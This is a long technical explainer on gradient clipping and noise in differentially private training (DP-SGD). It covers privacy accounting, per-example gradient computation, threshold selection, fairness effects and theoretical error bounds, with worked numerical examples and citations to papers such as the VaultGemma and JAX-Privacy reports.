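Many programs shuffle the data and read it in batches of fixed size instead of sampling it randomly, as in the first step. *JAX-Privacy* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026), which describes Google's library for private training, says that this hardly affects accuracy but invalidates a guarantee calculated for random sampling.

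DP-SGD is private for any loss, but it isn't guaranteed to train a good model. In *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?*, Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026) observe that the sharpest convergence rates for private nonconvex training assume a Lipschitz loss and a clipping threshold above the loss's Lipschitz constant G, so clipping never changes a gradient. They remove this assumption for optimisers such as Muon, whose steps do not depend on the gradient's length. Shortening a gradient then does no harm, but clipping can still change the direction of the average gradient and leave a bias of order min(σ, σ²/C). Their theorem also limits the privacy noise and step size, and none of their Muon experiments met its conditions.

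### How large the noise is

Consider a model with d = 1,000,000 parameters, a batch of 1,000 examples, a noise multiplier z = 1 and a clipping threshold C = 1. Each entry of the noise has standard deviation 1, so the noise added to the sum of the gradients has a norm of about √d = 1,000. Dividing by the batch size reduces that norm to about 1. The average of the clipped gradients has a norm of at most 1, which it reaches only if every gradient has norm at least 1 before clipping and they all point the same way.

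Training can still work because the noise spreads over a million directions, so its standard deviation along the true gradient is only 0.001. Nearly all of the noise is perpendicular to the gradient and does not affect the loss to first order, but it lengthens each step. If the clipped gradients partly cancel and their average has norm 0.1, the noise raises the expected squared norm of the gradient used in the step from 0.01 to about 1.01. For a β-smooth loss, the one-step inequality for SGD contains this squared norm, so the step size that minimizes the bound falls about a hundredfold.

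Larger batches help because the sum of the gradients grows while the noise added to it does not. With the same z, a batch of 10,000 reduces the noise in the average to 0.1. But a larger batch includes each example more often, so keeping the same ε requires a somewhat larger z. In Gaponov and colleagues' experiments with a small image classifier and a 30-million-parameter language model, the best batch size was 10 to 100 times larger with privacy than without.

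### How privacy loss accumulates

Every step reveals a little more about the data. The privacy loss for an outcome is the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under the two neighbouring datasets. If every example takes part in every step, the worst-case loss from one step follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 1/(2z²) and standard deviation 1/z. Over T steps, the means add up to T/(2z²), but the standard deviation grows only to √T/z.

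With z = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the accounting rules that Lee and Kifer describe give an ε of about 1 for one step and about 12 for 100 steps. ε grows much more slowly than the number of steps, at least while the spread of the privacy loss outweighs its mean.

Random sampling lowers the privacy loss much further. Most batches leave out any given example, and the observer doesn't know which ones include it. Abadi and colleagues tracked the loss with an accounting method that adds up the logarithms of its exponential moments, then converts the total to ε and δ. For 10,000 steps with q = 0.01, z = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, they obtained ε ≈ 1.26. The best earlier general theorem gave 9.34 for the same run. If every example took part in every step, with the same z, ε would be about 430. All these values are upper bounds, so the actual leakage may be smaller.

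### Matching the noise to the norm

The noise distribution determines which norm the clipping should limit. Laplace noise of scale b has a density proportional to exp(−|x|/b) in each entry. Shifting the noise by a vector v changes the log density by at most ‖v‖₁/b. An L1 sensitivity of Δ₁ and a scale of b = Δ₁/ε therefore give ε-differential privacy with δ = 0.

For Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, the logarithm changes by a random amount with mean ‖v‖₂²/(2s²) and standard deviation ‖v‖₂/s, so only the L2 norm of the shift v matters. The change has no upper limit, though very large values are rare, so the Gaussian guarantee needs a positive δ.

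Value clipping is poorly suited to Gaussian noise, because capping each of a gradient's d entries at c still allows an L2 norm as large as c√d. With a million parameters, an L2 sensitivity of 1 therefore requires the cap of 0.001 calculated earlier.

The table compares the three bounds for a single release with ε of about 1 and a million parameters. Before clipping, both example gradients have L2 norm 1. One has a million equal entries and the other has a single nonzero entry. The middle columns give their L2 norms after clipping.

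| Bound and noise | Evenly spread gradient | Single-entry gradient | Norm of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm at most 1, Laplace | 0.001 | 1 | 1,400 |
| L2 norm at most 1, Gaussian | 1 | 1 | 5,000 |
| Entries at most 0.001, Gaussian | 1 | 0.001 | 5,000 |

The L1 bound is the best choice for the single-entry gradient, but it shrinks the evenly spread one almost to zero. The L2 bound affects both equally, so it is a safer default for neural networks.

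Xiao, Wan and Devadas (2023), in *Geometry of Sensitivity*, use hybrid clipping, which limits both the L2 norm of the whole gradient and the size of its largest entry (the L-infinity norm). For the image classifier ResNet22, they found that a suitable cap on the entries hardly changed the gradients.

On its own, the cap does not reduce the noise needed. Suppose the L2 limit is 1 and the cap on each entry is 0.01. A gradient with 10,000 entries of 0.01 satisfies both limits and still has L2 norm 1, so the cap has not lowered the L2 sensitivity. Xiao and colleagues prove more generally that, for any combination of such norm limits, the best Gaussian noise has equal size in every direction.

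Their gains come from two additions. The first sets different limits for different parts of the parameter space, since real gradients concentrate in relatively few directions. Suppose the part of each gradient in 100 chosen directions has norm at most 1, and the part in the remaining million has norm at most 0.1. The best division of the noise then has a norm of about z(1 × √100 + 0.1 × √1,000,000) = 110z, compared with about 1,000z for equal noise everywhere. The choice of directions must not reveal private data.

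The second addition samples coordinates as well as examples, so each example affects only a random part of the gradient. The cap helps here because it rules out gradients with a single nonzero entry. If half the coordinates remain, such a gradient has a 50 per cent chance of keeping its whole norm, whereas an evenly spread gradient keeps about 71 per cent of its norm.

With these methods, Xiao and colleagues trained ResNet22 on CIFAR-10 to 69.7 per cent accuracy at ε = 2 and 81.6 per cent at ε = 8. They report noise variance almost ten times lower than that of standard DP-SGD under the same setup.

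### Why clipping the batch average is not enough

As in the earlier batch of ten examples, one large enough gradient can reverse a batch-clipped average, changing it by 2C however many other examples the batch contains. The average then needs noise of standard deviation 2zC in every entry, compared with zC/B under per-example clipping.

In the example with a million parameters and a batch of 1,000, the noise would have norm 2,000 instead of 1, while the signal would still be at most 1. (Some papers define neighbouring datasets by replacing an example instead of adding one. Per-example clipping then has a sensitivity of 2C too, but in the sum, which leaves only 2C/B in the average.)

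A program that clips the average but adds noise meant for per-example clipping therefore adds 2,000 times too little. The training run would look normal. McKenna and colleagues warn that a flawed privacy mechanism often works "too well", since the model trains smoothly and its accuracy improves. In JAX-Privacy, the clipping function carries its own sensitivity, which helps keep the noise consistent with that sensitivity. The library also handles gradients with undefined values, which rescaling can't shrink.

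### The cost of per-example gradients

Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, normally returns only their sum over a batch. At four bytes per number, storing each example's gradient separately takes 4 gigabytes apiece for a model with a billion parameters. Computing the gradients one at a time avoids this but wastes most of a graphics processor's ability to work in parallel. Lee and Kifer put the slowdown at up to a factor of 100.

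But clipping requires only the norm of each gradient. Given the norms, the program can multiply each example's loss by min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖₂), hold these factors constant, and run backpropagation again. The gradient of the reweighted total loss is exactly the sum of the clipped gradients. Lee and Kifer's version was 54 to 94 times faster than the one-at-a-time method on batches of 128.

Ghost clipping also finds the norms without forming the gradients. In a linear layer that processes one vector per example, the gradient for the weight matrix is the outer product of the layer's input a and the loss gradient e at its output, so its norm is ‖a‖₂‖e‖₂. A layer with 2,048 inputs and 8,192 outputs has 16.8 million weights, but this calculation uses only the 10,240 entries of a and e.

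For a text, the gradient adds up such products over all the tokens, and its squared norm is

Σᵢⱼ ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩⟨eᵢ, eⱼ⟩

where i and j run over the tokens. This takes two tables with one entry for every pair of tokens. For a text of 1,024 tokens, the tables hold 2.1 million numbers, far fewer than the gradient. For 4,096 tokens they hold 33.6 million, twice as many as the gradient, so the method no longer saves memory on this layer.

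Ullah and colleagues instead estimate the norms by multiplying by a random matrix with only 32 columns. For the largest layers of Llama 3.2 1B and texts of 4,096 tokens, this cut peak memory by 39 per cent. An estimate that is too low lets through a gradient with a norm above C, so the same privacy guarantee requires more noise. At ε = 0.7, z rose from 4.07 to 4.35. At ε = 2, the fine-tuned model classified 95.6 per cent of BBC news articles correctly, compared with 94.1 per cent when trained with exact norms, and the two methods were within 0.1 points of each other on question answering.

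The JAX-Privacy library avoids ghost clipping because that method needs special code for each type of layer, usually takes two backward passes and is hard to check. Instead, the library computes per-example gradients in small parallel groups. In its developers' tests on a single consumer graphics card, with models of about 1 to 100 million parameters, private training ran at 41 to 50 per cent of ordinary speed for convolutional networks, 62 to 75 per cent for transformers and 80 to 100 per cent for state-space models, another kind of sequence model.

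A program can also clip each layer separately, as soon as it has that layer's gradient. If each of m layers has a threshold of C/√m, the whole gradient still has norm at most C, although its direction can change. In *FlashDP*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined the operations for each layer into a single pass and reached 90 per cent of non-private speed on the 13-billion-parameter Llama model, using four A100 processors. This result doesn't show whether a private model of that size would perform well.

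### Networks that need no clipping

In *DP-SGD Without Clipping*, Béthune, Masséna and colleagues return to a provable gradient bound by designing the network to have one. Their method requires inputs of bounded norm and a loss that is Lipschitz in the network's outputs, as the usual classification loss is. After each step, the program must also shrink any weight matrix that can stretch a vector by more than a chosen factor. This shrinking uses no private data beyond the noisy update, so it does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

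The chain rule then bounds the gradient layer by layer. In the earlier example with 20 layers, an input of norm 1 and stretching factors of 2, the bound for one layer was about 524,000. With factors of 1, it is 1 for each layer and √20, or about 4.5, for all the weights together. Factors of ½ would lower the bound for one layer to about 0.000002, but the output would hardly depend on the input, and training would be nearly impossible.

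The signal can still be weak when the factors are 1, because the noise depends on the bound and stays the same even if the actual gradients are much smaller. Béthune and colleagues therefore favour layers that preserve the length of the gradient as it passes back through the network. Such layers, especially convolutional ones, are hard to build exactly, and the architectures that work well differ from the usual designs.

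They compared the method with DP-SGD at ε = 1 on nine two-class tabular datasets. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. DP-SGD did better on six datasets, the new method did better on two, and they tied on one. Most differences were about one point or less. The exceptions were a marketing dataset, on which DP-SGD led by 90.0 to 82.2 per cent, and a yeast dataset, on which the new method led by 75.1 to 66.8. The yeast dataset has only 1,187 training examples and about 300 for validation, so that lead is weak evidence. Both methods' scores are the best from a search over settings, and the stated ε does not include the privacy loss from that search.

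The advantage in speed is clearer. Limiting the weight matrices takes the same time for any batch size. On convolutional networks with up to 2 million parameters, the method used less time and memory than three DP-SGD implementations.

### How the largest private language models clip

Large language models trained with differential privacy still use per-example L2 clipping. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest such models had hundreds of millions of parameters at the start of 2025. McKenna, Huang and colleagues trained BERT models, which fill in missing words, with up to 778 million parameters. They used a clipping threshold of 1.0 throughout, which was low enough to clip most of the gradients.

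Google then trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model, privately from the start. When it appeared in 2025, it was the largest open-weight language model trained this way. In a June talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) still used it as the example of private training at production scale.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a training program that computed and clipped the gradients of four sequences at a time on each of 2,048 chips, repeating this 64 times before each update. Each update could therefore include up to 524,288 sequences, slightly more than the expected batch size of 517,989. The noise multiplier was 0.614, so with a billion parameters, the noise in the average gradient had a norm of about 0.04C. With a batch of 1,000 and the same multiplier, the norm would have been about 19C.

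After 100,000 updates, the privacy guarantee was ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. When Google's researchers prompted the model with the beginnings of about a million training passages, they detected no memorised continuations, while every non-private Gemma model they tested produced some.

McKenna, Andrew and colleagues report that Google has used JAX-Privacy to privately fine-tune larger models, with several billion parameters. Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data, so the model may still reveal what it memorised earlier. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) used a per-example clipping threshold of 1.0 for four models with one to two billion parameters, including VaultGemma. It also includes runs with clipping but no noise, to separate the two effects. Those runs have no differential privacy guarantee, because clipping limits an example's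 influence but does not hide it.

The privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as one example, which for VaultGemma is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document can fill several sequences, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. DP-SGD clips each sequence's gradient separately, so k such sequences in the same batch can together change the sum by up to k times C. For seven copies of one sequence, the general rule for groups guarantees only ε ≤ 14, with a larger δ.

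## Choosing the threshold in private training

In DP-SGD, raising the clipping threshold C reduces the clipping bias but increases the noise in proportion to C. Once the user has fixed the batch size and the number of steps, the privacy target determines the noise multiplier z but not C, because ε is the same for every threshold.

### Balancing bias and noise

Suppose a model has one parameter w and the loss ½(w − y)², where 90 per cent of the labels are 0 and 10 per cent are 10. The average loss is smallest at w = 1. For any clipping threshold C up to 9, training settles around w = C/9, where the average clipped gradient, 0.9w − 0.1C, is zero. Suppose also that the privacy noise gives the final w a standard deviation of 0.1C around this point.

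| C | Resting point | Distance from the minimum | Fluctuation | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.1 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

The best threshold is about 5, but it rises to about 7.5 if a larger batch halves the noise, so a value that suits one dataset or privacy level may not suit another. Gradient sizes also differ between tasks. *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* (Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues, 2019) compared fixed thresholds between 0.28 and 0.85 for recognising handwritten characters, and between 16 and 135 for a logistic regression on Stack Overflow posts.

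### When every gradient exceeds the threshold

If C is smaller than every gradient norm, clipping turns each gradient gᵢ into C·gᵢ/‖gᵢ‖₂. With a batch size of B, a step of plain DP-SGD is then

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (ηC/B)(Σᵢ gᵢ/‖gᵢ‖₂ + zN)

where N is a vector of independent standard Gaussian entries. C and the step size η appear only as a product, so halving C and doubling η gives exactly the same run. (If there is a penalty on the weights, its strength must be halved too.) Lowering C further no longer improves the ratio of signal to noise, because both shrink together.

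This case is common in practice. *Automatic Clipping* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that when GPT-2 was trained privately to generate text, with C = 0.1, clipping shortened every per-example gradient at every step. In several text-classification tasks, it shortened 20 to 60 per cent of them on average.

The link between C and η also helps explain why results can look sensitive to the threshold. When Bu and colleagues reran an experiment with the image classifier ResNet18 on ImageNet, accuracy fell from 45 per cent to 31 per cent when they doubled C and to 0.1 per cent when they quadrupled it. They point out that accuracy dropped similarly in an earlier study even without noise. Extra noise therefore can't be the whole explanation, and a likely cause is that the step size had become too large. With Adam, which is nearly unaffected by rescaling all gradients, low thresholds gave almost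 identical results.

### Tuning a fixed threshold

The simplest approach is to try several values of the threshold C and keep the best. Since the best step size depends on C, a full search has to try combinations of the two. With five candidates for each, that takes 25 training runs instead of five, and each run on the private data reveals some information about that data.

*Beyond Uniform Lipschitz Condition in Differentially Private Optimization* (Das et al., 2022) narrows the range of clipping thresholds to try when the loss is convex and the model can fit all the data. It gives each example its own Lipschitz constant, which bounds the norm of that example's gradient, and recommends trying thresholds only up to the smallest of these constants. The rule applies to training a softmax layer, which turns features into class probabilities, on top of a network already trained on public data.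 An example's gradient norm in this setting is at most √2 times the norm of its feature vector. If the feature norms range from 5 to 50, the largest threshold to try is about 7, the smallest Lipschitz constant, instead of about 71, the largest.

Such a low threshold is plausible in this setting because, when all the examples share a minimum, clipping cannot make training stall anywhere else. Das and colleagues report that experiments on eight datasets supported the rule. The smallest constant depends on the private data, so the user needs to have a public estimate of it or rescale the features to a known length.

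### Following a quantile

Andrew and colleagues instead adjust C during training so that a chosen fraction p of the gradients have norms below it. They work in federated learning, where each user's device trains a copy of the model and sends back the change. Their method clips that whole change, which protects all of a user's data, but it works the same way for per-example gradients.

The target for the threshold C is the p-quantile of the norms, which minimises the average of a convex loss in C. For a single norm, the slope of this loss is 1 − p if the norm is at most C and −p otherwise. The average slope is the fraction of norms at or below C, minus p, so it is zero at the quantile. The slope never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so the theory of online gradient descent with bounded gradients applies to updating the threshold, even though the gradients of the model's own loss have no such bound.

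In practice they use a multiplicative update:

C ← C · exp(−0.2(b − p))

Here b is the fraction of users whose change had norm at most C, plus Gaussian noise. If p = 0.5 and every change exceeds C, the threshold grows tenfold in about 25 rounds. Andrew and colleagues start from a low threshold of 0.1 because one that starts too high may add overwhelming noise to the model before it comes down.

Estimating b adds little privacy loss because each user contributes only one bit. With 100 users per round and a total privacy loss equivalent to z = 1, the noise multiplier for the model updates rises only from 1 to 1.005. On five of six tasks, setting p = 0.5 did as well as the best fixed threshold chosen in hindsight. These tests used a noise level at which accuracy was just beginning to fall. The paper calculates that reaching ε = 5 with δ = 10⁻⁹ at an acceptable loss of accuracy would take between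 570 and 8,550 users per round, out of a million.

Clipping at a quantile of the gradient norms can leave a bias that longer training does not remove. In the example with labels 0 and 10, the median gradient norm is |w|, because 90 per cent of the gradients equal w. When w is between 0 and 5, clipping at the median shrinks the other gradients to −w, so the average is 0.9w − 0.1w = 0.8w. Training therefore drives both w and the threshold to 0, and the rare examples labelled 10 lose almost all their influence.

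*On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping* analyses an idealised version of the method that always clips at the exact quantile.

The 2024 paper credits that version to earlier work on training with corrupted data. Shulgin (2026), in *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning*, shows that some bias remains at any fixed quantile, and that changing the quantile and the step size over time removes it. In the example, any quantile above 0.9 leaves all the gradients intact. But a higher quantile means a higher C, so reducing the bias this way in private training requires adding more noise.

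Partohaghighi, Marcia and colleagues (2026), in *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, adjust C according to the singular values of one of the model's weight matrices instead of gradient norms. The weights are already differentially private, so using them does not weaken the privacy guarantee. The paper reports better accuracy than with a fixed threshold, but the method has several settings of its own, including a target range described as empirical.

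### Normalising every gradient

Automatic clipping, the method that Bu and colleagues propose, removes C altogether. It replaces each gradient g with

g/(‖g‖₂ + 0.01)

The result always has norm below 1, so noise with standard deviation z gives the usual privacy guarantee. The user tunes only the step size. In the reported tests, this cut the computation needed for tuning fivefold, and accuracy matched or exceeded the best earlier results on a range of image and language tasks.

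The constant 0.01 preserves a little information about each gradient's length. Without it, gradients can cancel over a wide region, as clipped gradients did in the earlier example with losses ½(w − 3)² and ½(w + 3)². With the constant, the average at w = 1 is about 0.001, which has the same sign as the true gradient but is about a thousand times smaller.

Bu and colleagues prove that automatic clipping converges at the same asymptotic rate as ordinary SGD, but they assume symmetric gradient noise. Without symmetry, the bias can be severe. In the example with labels 0 and 10, automatic clipping settles at about w = 0.001, almost the same value as with clipping at the median.

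### Muon and the length of the gradient

After clipping, Muon averages recent gradients for each weight matrix and sets all the singular values of that average to 1, which discards its length. Clipping therefore does harm only where it changes the direction of the average gradient.

With Muon, C no longer affects the length of the step, but it still affects the ratio of signal to noise. Once C exceeds most gradient norms, raising it adds noise and hardly any signal. The experiments by Gaponov and colleagues don't show how much this matters, because they all used C = 1.

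At ε = 8, private Muon had the lowest average test loss on CIFAR-10 at every batch size but one, though its results overlapped with those of DP-SGD and private Adam for batches of 128 to 1,024. On a 30-million-parameter language model, Muon did best with small batches, but private Adam reached the lowest loss overall, 6.33 compared with 6.51 for Muon. Without privacy, Muon beat Adam and SGD at every batch size. The language-model results come from single runs.

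### Separate thresholds for layers and coordinates

With one threshold for the whole gradient, layers with large gradients can dominate the norm, so clipping shrinks the other layers' gradients too. Giving each layer its own threshold avoids this, but the relative sizes of the thresholds then matter. If the noise is equal in every entry, a layer with twice the threshold can have twice the signal. Trying every combination of thresholds soon becomes impractical, since five candidate values for each of ten layers give almost ten million combinations.

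In *AdaCliP*, Pichapati, Suresh and colleagues (2019) use a separate scale for each coordinate of the gradient. Their algorithm subtracts an estimate of each coordinate's mean, divides by that coordinate's scale, clips the resulting vector to L2 norm 1 and adds noise. It then reverses the scaling and the subtraction. They prove that, for a given limit on the average squared norm before clipping, the noise is smallest when each scale is proportional to √sᵢ, where sᵢ is the coordinate's standard deviation. The norm of the noise is then proportional to Σᵢ sᵢ, compared with √(d Σᵢ sᵢ²) for equal scales, where d is the number of coordinates.

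Suppose 100 entries have standard deviation 1 and 9,900 have standard deviation 0.01. The two quantities are 199 and about 1,005, so the noise is about five times smaller. If all the entries vary equally, there is no gain. The algorithm has to estimate the means and standard deviations from gradients that already contain noise. Pichapati and colleagues report much better accuracy than earlier methods on MNIST, but Andrew and colleagues note that one of the algorithm's settings is hard to tune.

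### Groups with larger gradients

Clipping shrinks the largest gradients the most, and these often come from examples of groups that are rare in the training data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested this on MNIST by cutting the number of training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500. Early in training without clipping or noise, the average gradient for the 8s had norm 12, while the average gradients for the common digits had norms below 3. If single examples had gradients of these sizes, clipping to norm 1 would reduce the influence of an 8 relative to another digit at least fourfold.

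Without privacy, the model recognised 97 per cent of the 8s and 99 per cent of the 2s. With DP-SGD at C = 1 and ε = 6.23, it recognised 77 per cent of the 8s and 98 per cent of the 2s. With clipping but no noise, it recognised 93 per cent of the 8s, so most of the drop appeared only when clipping and noise were combined. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, too few for their clipped gradients to average out much of the noise.

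Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern in other tasks. They trained a gender classifier on 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces, and private training reduced accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. The two sets came from different collections, so they differed in more than skin colour. In a test with 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English, the private models classified the Standard American English tweets almost perfectly but lost much more accuracy on the African-American English ones. Rarity is not the only factor, though, since a private species classifier still did well on reptiles, which were relatively rare.

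*SoftAdaClip* (Soleymani, Dadsetan and Rudzicz, 2025) combines the quantile method with a smoother rule to try to reduce such gaps. The rule multiplies each gradient by tanh(C/‖g‖₂), which keeps its norm below C. With C = 1, gradients of norm 1, 3 and 12 are scaled to norms of 0.76, 0.96 and 0.998, whereas ordinary clipping gives all three norm 1. Compared with ordinary clipping, the rule therefore gives very large gradients up to 31 per cent more influence relative to those near the threshold, but it hardly distinguishes a gradient of norm 3 from one of norm 12.

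They tested the method at ε = 8 on clinical notes, intensive-care records and census income data, with five random seeds. They measured the difference in loss between groups defined by gender, age or ethnicity. SoftAdaClip had the smallest gap in seven of nine cases. It reduced the average gap by up to 87 per cent compared with DP-SGD and up to 48 per cent compared with the quantile method. The smooth rule with a fixed threshold gave no consistent benefit, and accuracy was up to one percentage point lower than with the quantile method.

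A smaller gap in loss between groups does not always mean the disadvantaged group is better off. Soleymani and colleagues compare their income model with an earlier method. The earlier method had average losses of 0.18 for women and 0.39 for men, while their model had average losses of 0.364 and 0.532. The gap fell from 0.21 to 0.168, but the loss was higher for both groups. The two results come from separate studies, so the methods may not explain the whole difference. In their main tests, Soleymani and colleagues added up losses instead of averaging them, so the size of a group can affect the gap.

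### A lower limit on the noise

No rule for choosing C can reduce the noise multiplier z that privacy requires. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) derives a lower bound on z for one pass over shuffled data split into M batches. The adversary sees every noisy update and knows each batch's size and the sum of its clipped gradients, excluding the target example's. Subtracting that sum leaves only noise in every batch except the one that contains the target. The proof assumes that the target's gradient norm reaches C.

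The adversary can measure its M observations along the direction of the target's gradient and divide them by zC, which gives M standard Gaussian numbers. If the target was in the data, one of them is higher by 1/z. The largest of M standard Gaussian numbers is typically a little below √(2 ln M), so a shift larger than that tends to stand out. Ertan and van Dijk prove that if z is below 1/√(2 ln M), the adversary can detect the target at least half the time, with a false-alarm rate of at most 1/√(4π ln M).

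For CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, M is 390, so the limit on z is 0.29 and the false-alarm rate is at most 12 per cent. The limit falls slowly as M grows, reaching 0.17 for 23 million batches. Sampling each batch at random instead of shuffling gives the same limit on z, but a somewhat weaker guarantee of detection.

C cancels in this argument because it scales the target's largest possible contribution and the noise equally. The limit applies even if no gradient in the actual dataset reaches C, since differential privacy covers every example someone could add. The exception is a loss with a proven gradient bound below C, where the user could lower C to that bound.

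Meeting the limit is far from enough to ensure privacy. At z = 0.29, a separate calculation for CIFAR-10 gives ε of at least 19.5 after one pass and 219 after 25. Even this much noise cut the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 80.1 to 40.4 per cent in Ertan and van Dijk's experiments, after ten passes with batches of 128. With batches of 512, where the limit is 0.33, accuracy fell less, from 70.5 to 59.8 per cent. They tuned C for the noisy runs but took the other settings from training without noise, so better tuning might recover some of the loss. The limit assumes an adversary stronger than one who sees only the finished model, and Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to this standard worst-case assumption, not to DP-SGD itself.

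### How well the improvements hold up

Privacy noise makes results vary more between runs, so a method can appear better by chance. In *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) retested 11 recent methods for private image classification, using paired statistical tests to separate real gains from chance. Under the original conditions, all 11 gave results consistent with their papers. With other datasets or model designs, only seven fully achieved the reported improvement.

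The 11 methods include changes to network design and data augmentation as well as clipping, so the figure of seven is not a success rate for clipping rules. Bao and Bindschaedler found that some papers behind the disappointing methods had reported a single run, tested few tasks or not checked which part of the method produced the gain.

Bu and colleagues observe that most experimental work does not tune its settings privately, so the reported ε leaves out what the search reveals about the data. This biases comparisons between clipping rules in favour of those that need a careful search for C. A rule that works with its default settings may look no more accurate in a table of results, but its reported ε is closer to the full privacy loss.

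## What the worst-case bound costs in accuracy and privacy accounting

Guarantees for private training use a worst-case gradient norm in both the error bound and the privacy calculation. The error bound grows with the largest gradient any example could have, so one outlier can inflate it, as happened with the convergence bound RG/√T. The privacy calculation treats every example as if its gradient had norm C at every step. Theorists have replaced the worst case in the error bound with averages that can be far smaller. The privacy bound is harder to improve because attacks built around the worst case come close to reaching it.

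### Error rates with and without a worst-case constant

Suppose the loss is convex, the parameters lie in a domain of diameter 1, and the n training examples are random draws from some distribution. If every example's loss is G-Lipschitz, the best (ε, δ)-private algorithms bring the expected risk within about

G(1/√n + √d/(nε))

of its minimum, ignoring constants and logarithms. The term G/√n is the error that one pass of ordinary SGD already has, and the other term comes from the privacy noise. With a million examples, 10,000 parameters and ε = 1, the bracket is 0.001 + 0.0001. If G = 100, the guarantee is 0.11.

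Asi and colleagues' 2024 paper on heavy tails uses mean estimation to show why a single G can be a poor summary of the gradients. The loss ½‖w − s‖₂² is smallest on average when w is the mean of the data points s, and its gradient is w − s. G is finite only if every possible data point lies in a bounded region, and the farthest point determines its value.

They assume bounds on moments instead. Let L be the largest gradient norm that a random example has anywhere in the domain, which is that example's own Lipschitz constant. Let Gₖ bound the k-th root of the average of Lᵏ. Their algorithm then reaches an excess risk of about

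G₂/√n + Gₖ(√d/(nε))^(1−1/k)

For k = 4 and G₂ = G₄ = 1, the example gives 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002, which is 55 times smaller than 0.11. As k grows, the formula approaches the one for Lipschitz losses.

The guarantee improves so much because a fourth moment of 1 makes very large gradients extremely rare. A gradient has norm 100 with probability at most 1/100⁴, or one in a hundred million, so a dataset of a million examples would probably contain none. If only the second moment is known to be at most 1, one example in 10,000 may have norm 100. The guarantee is then 0.011, which is still ten times better than in the worst case.

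### How clipping reaches the faster rate

With clipping at C, the privacy noise contributes about C√d/(nε) to the error. The rest of the cost is the clipping bias. An example with L > C loses at most L of its gradient's length, and since L/C is above 1, L is at most Lᵏ/Cᵏ⁻¹. The average loss of length is therefore at most Gₖᵏ/Cᵏ⁻¹. (Asi and colleagues use a version of this bound that is smaller by a factor of k − 1.)

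For the example with k = 4, the two parts are:

| C | Noise | Bias, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |

The clipping bias and the privacy noise balance at C = Gₖ(nε/√d)^(1/k), which is 10 here. Clipping at that threshold affects at most one example in 10,000, a much smaller share than in many practical runs.

It took some work to turn this calculation into a theorem because the error depends on the squared bias, whose average over datasets can depend on the 2k-th moment, which may be infinite. An earlier analysis with this problem obtained the exponent 1 − 2/k instead of 1 − 1/k, which raises the privacy term in the example from 0.001 to 0.01. Asi and colleagues use the fact that the bias is small for most datasets, even if its average square is not. Their algorithm splits the data into groups, trains on each group and chooses a result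 that lies close to most of the others. It repeats this in phases, each with a stronger penalty for moving away from the previous result.

The general algorithm is far too slow for the example. Its training subroutine can require about n³ρ/d gradients, where ρ is roughly ε²/ln(1/δ). With δ = 10⁻⁶, that is about seven million passes over the data. For smooth losses, the algorithm that counts clipped steps needs close to one pass, but only if β is below about 10 in the example, ignoring constants and logarithms.

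A simpler method works when each example has a known bound on its gradient, such as the norm of the feature vector in logistic regression. The method replaces every example whose bound exceeds C with a dummy, then runs any private algorithm for C-Lipschitz losses. This attains the moment-based rate without the extra logarithmic factors.

All these methods need a value for Gₖ to set the threshold C. A wrong value can ruin the accuracy but not the privacy, because the algorithm still enforces C.

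Readers also have to check which moment a theorem bounds. *Differential Private Stochastic Optimization with Heavy-tailed Data* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) bounds the moment of the gradient's component in each direction, separately at each w. With d directions, the whole gradient can then have a norm of about √d times that bound, so the paper's best rate is √d times larger. In the example, the rate is 0.2 if the bound for each direction is 1. It is again 0.002 if that bound is 0.01, so that the whole gradient has norm about 1.

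Zhao and colleagues also analyse plain clipping, splitting its error into sampling error, clipping bias and privacy noise. Because the parameters depend on the data, the estimated gradient has to be accurate at all parameter values, which adds a term to their error bound. In the example with a bound of 1 per direction, this term is 3.2, far above the others. It dominates unless ε is at most 1/√d, or 0.01. A more elaborate estimator, which combines noisy averages from separate groups of examples, removes the term.

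### Why private algorithms cannot do much better

The moment-based rate matches a lower bound from earlier work, up to logarithmic factors. An example shows where the power 1 − 1/k comes from. A fraction p of the examples have gradients of norm p^(−1/k), all pointing in one unknown direction, and the rest have gradient zero, so the k-th moment is p × (1/p) = 1.

The informative gradients sum to a vector of length np · p^(−1/k). Hiding any one of them with Gaussian noise requires noise of norm about p^(−1/k)√d/ε, which is as large as the sum when p = √d/(nε). In the example, p is 0.0001, so the dataset has 100 informative examples with gradients of norm 10. An algorithm that can't find their direction has an excess risk of about 0.0001 × 10 = 0.001, the same as the privacy term in the rate. This argument covers only Gaussian noise, but the lower bound rules out a much better rate for any private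 method.

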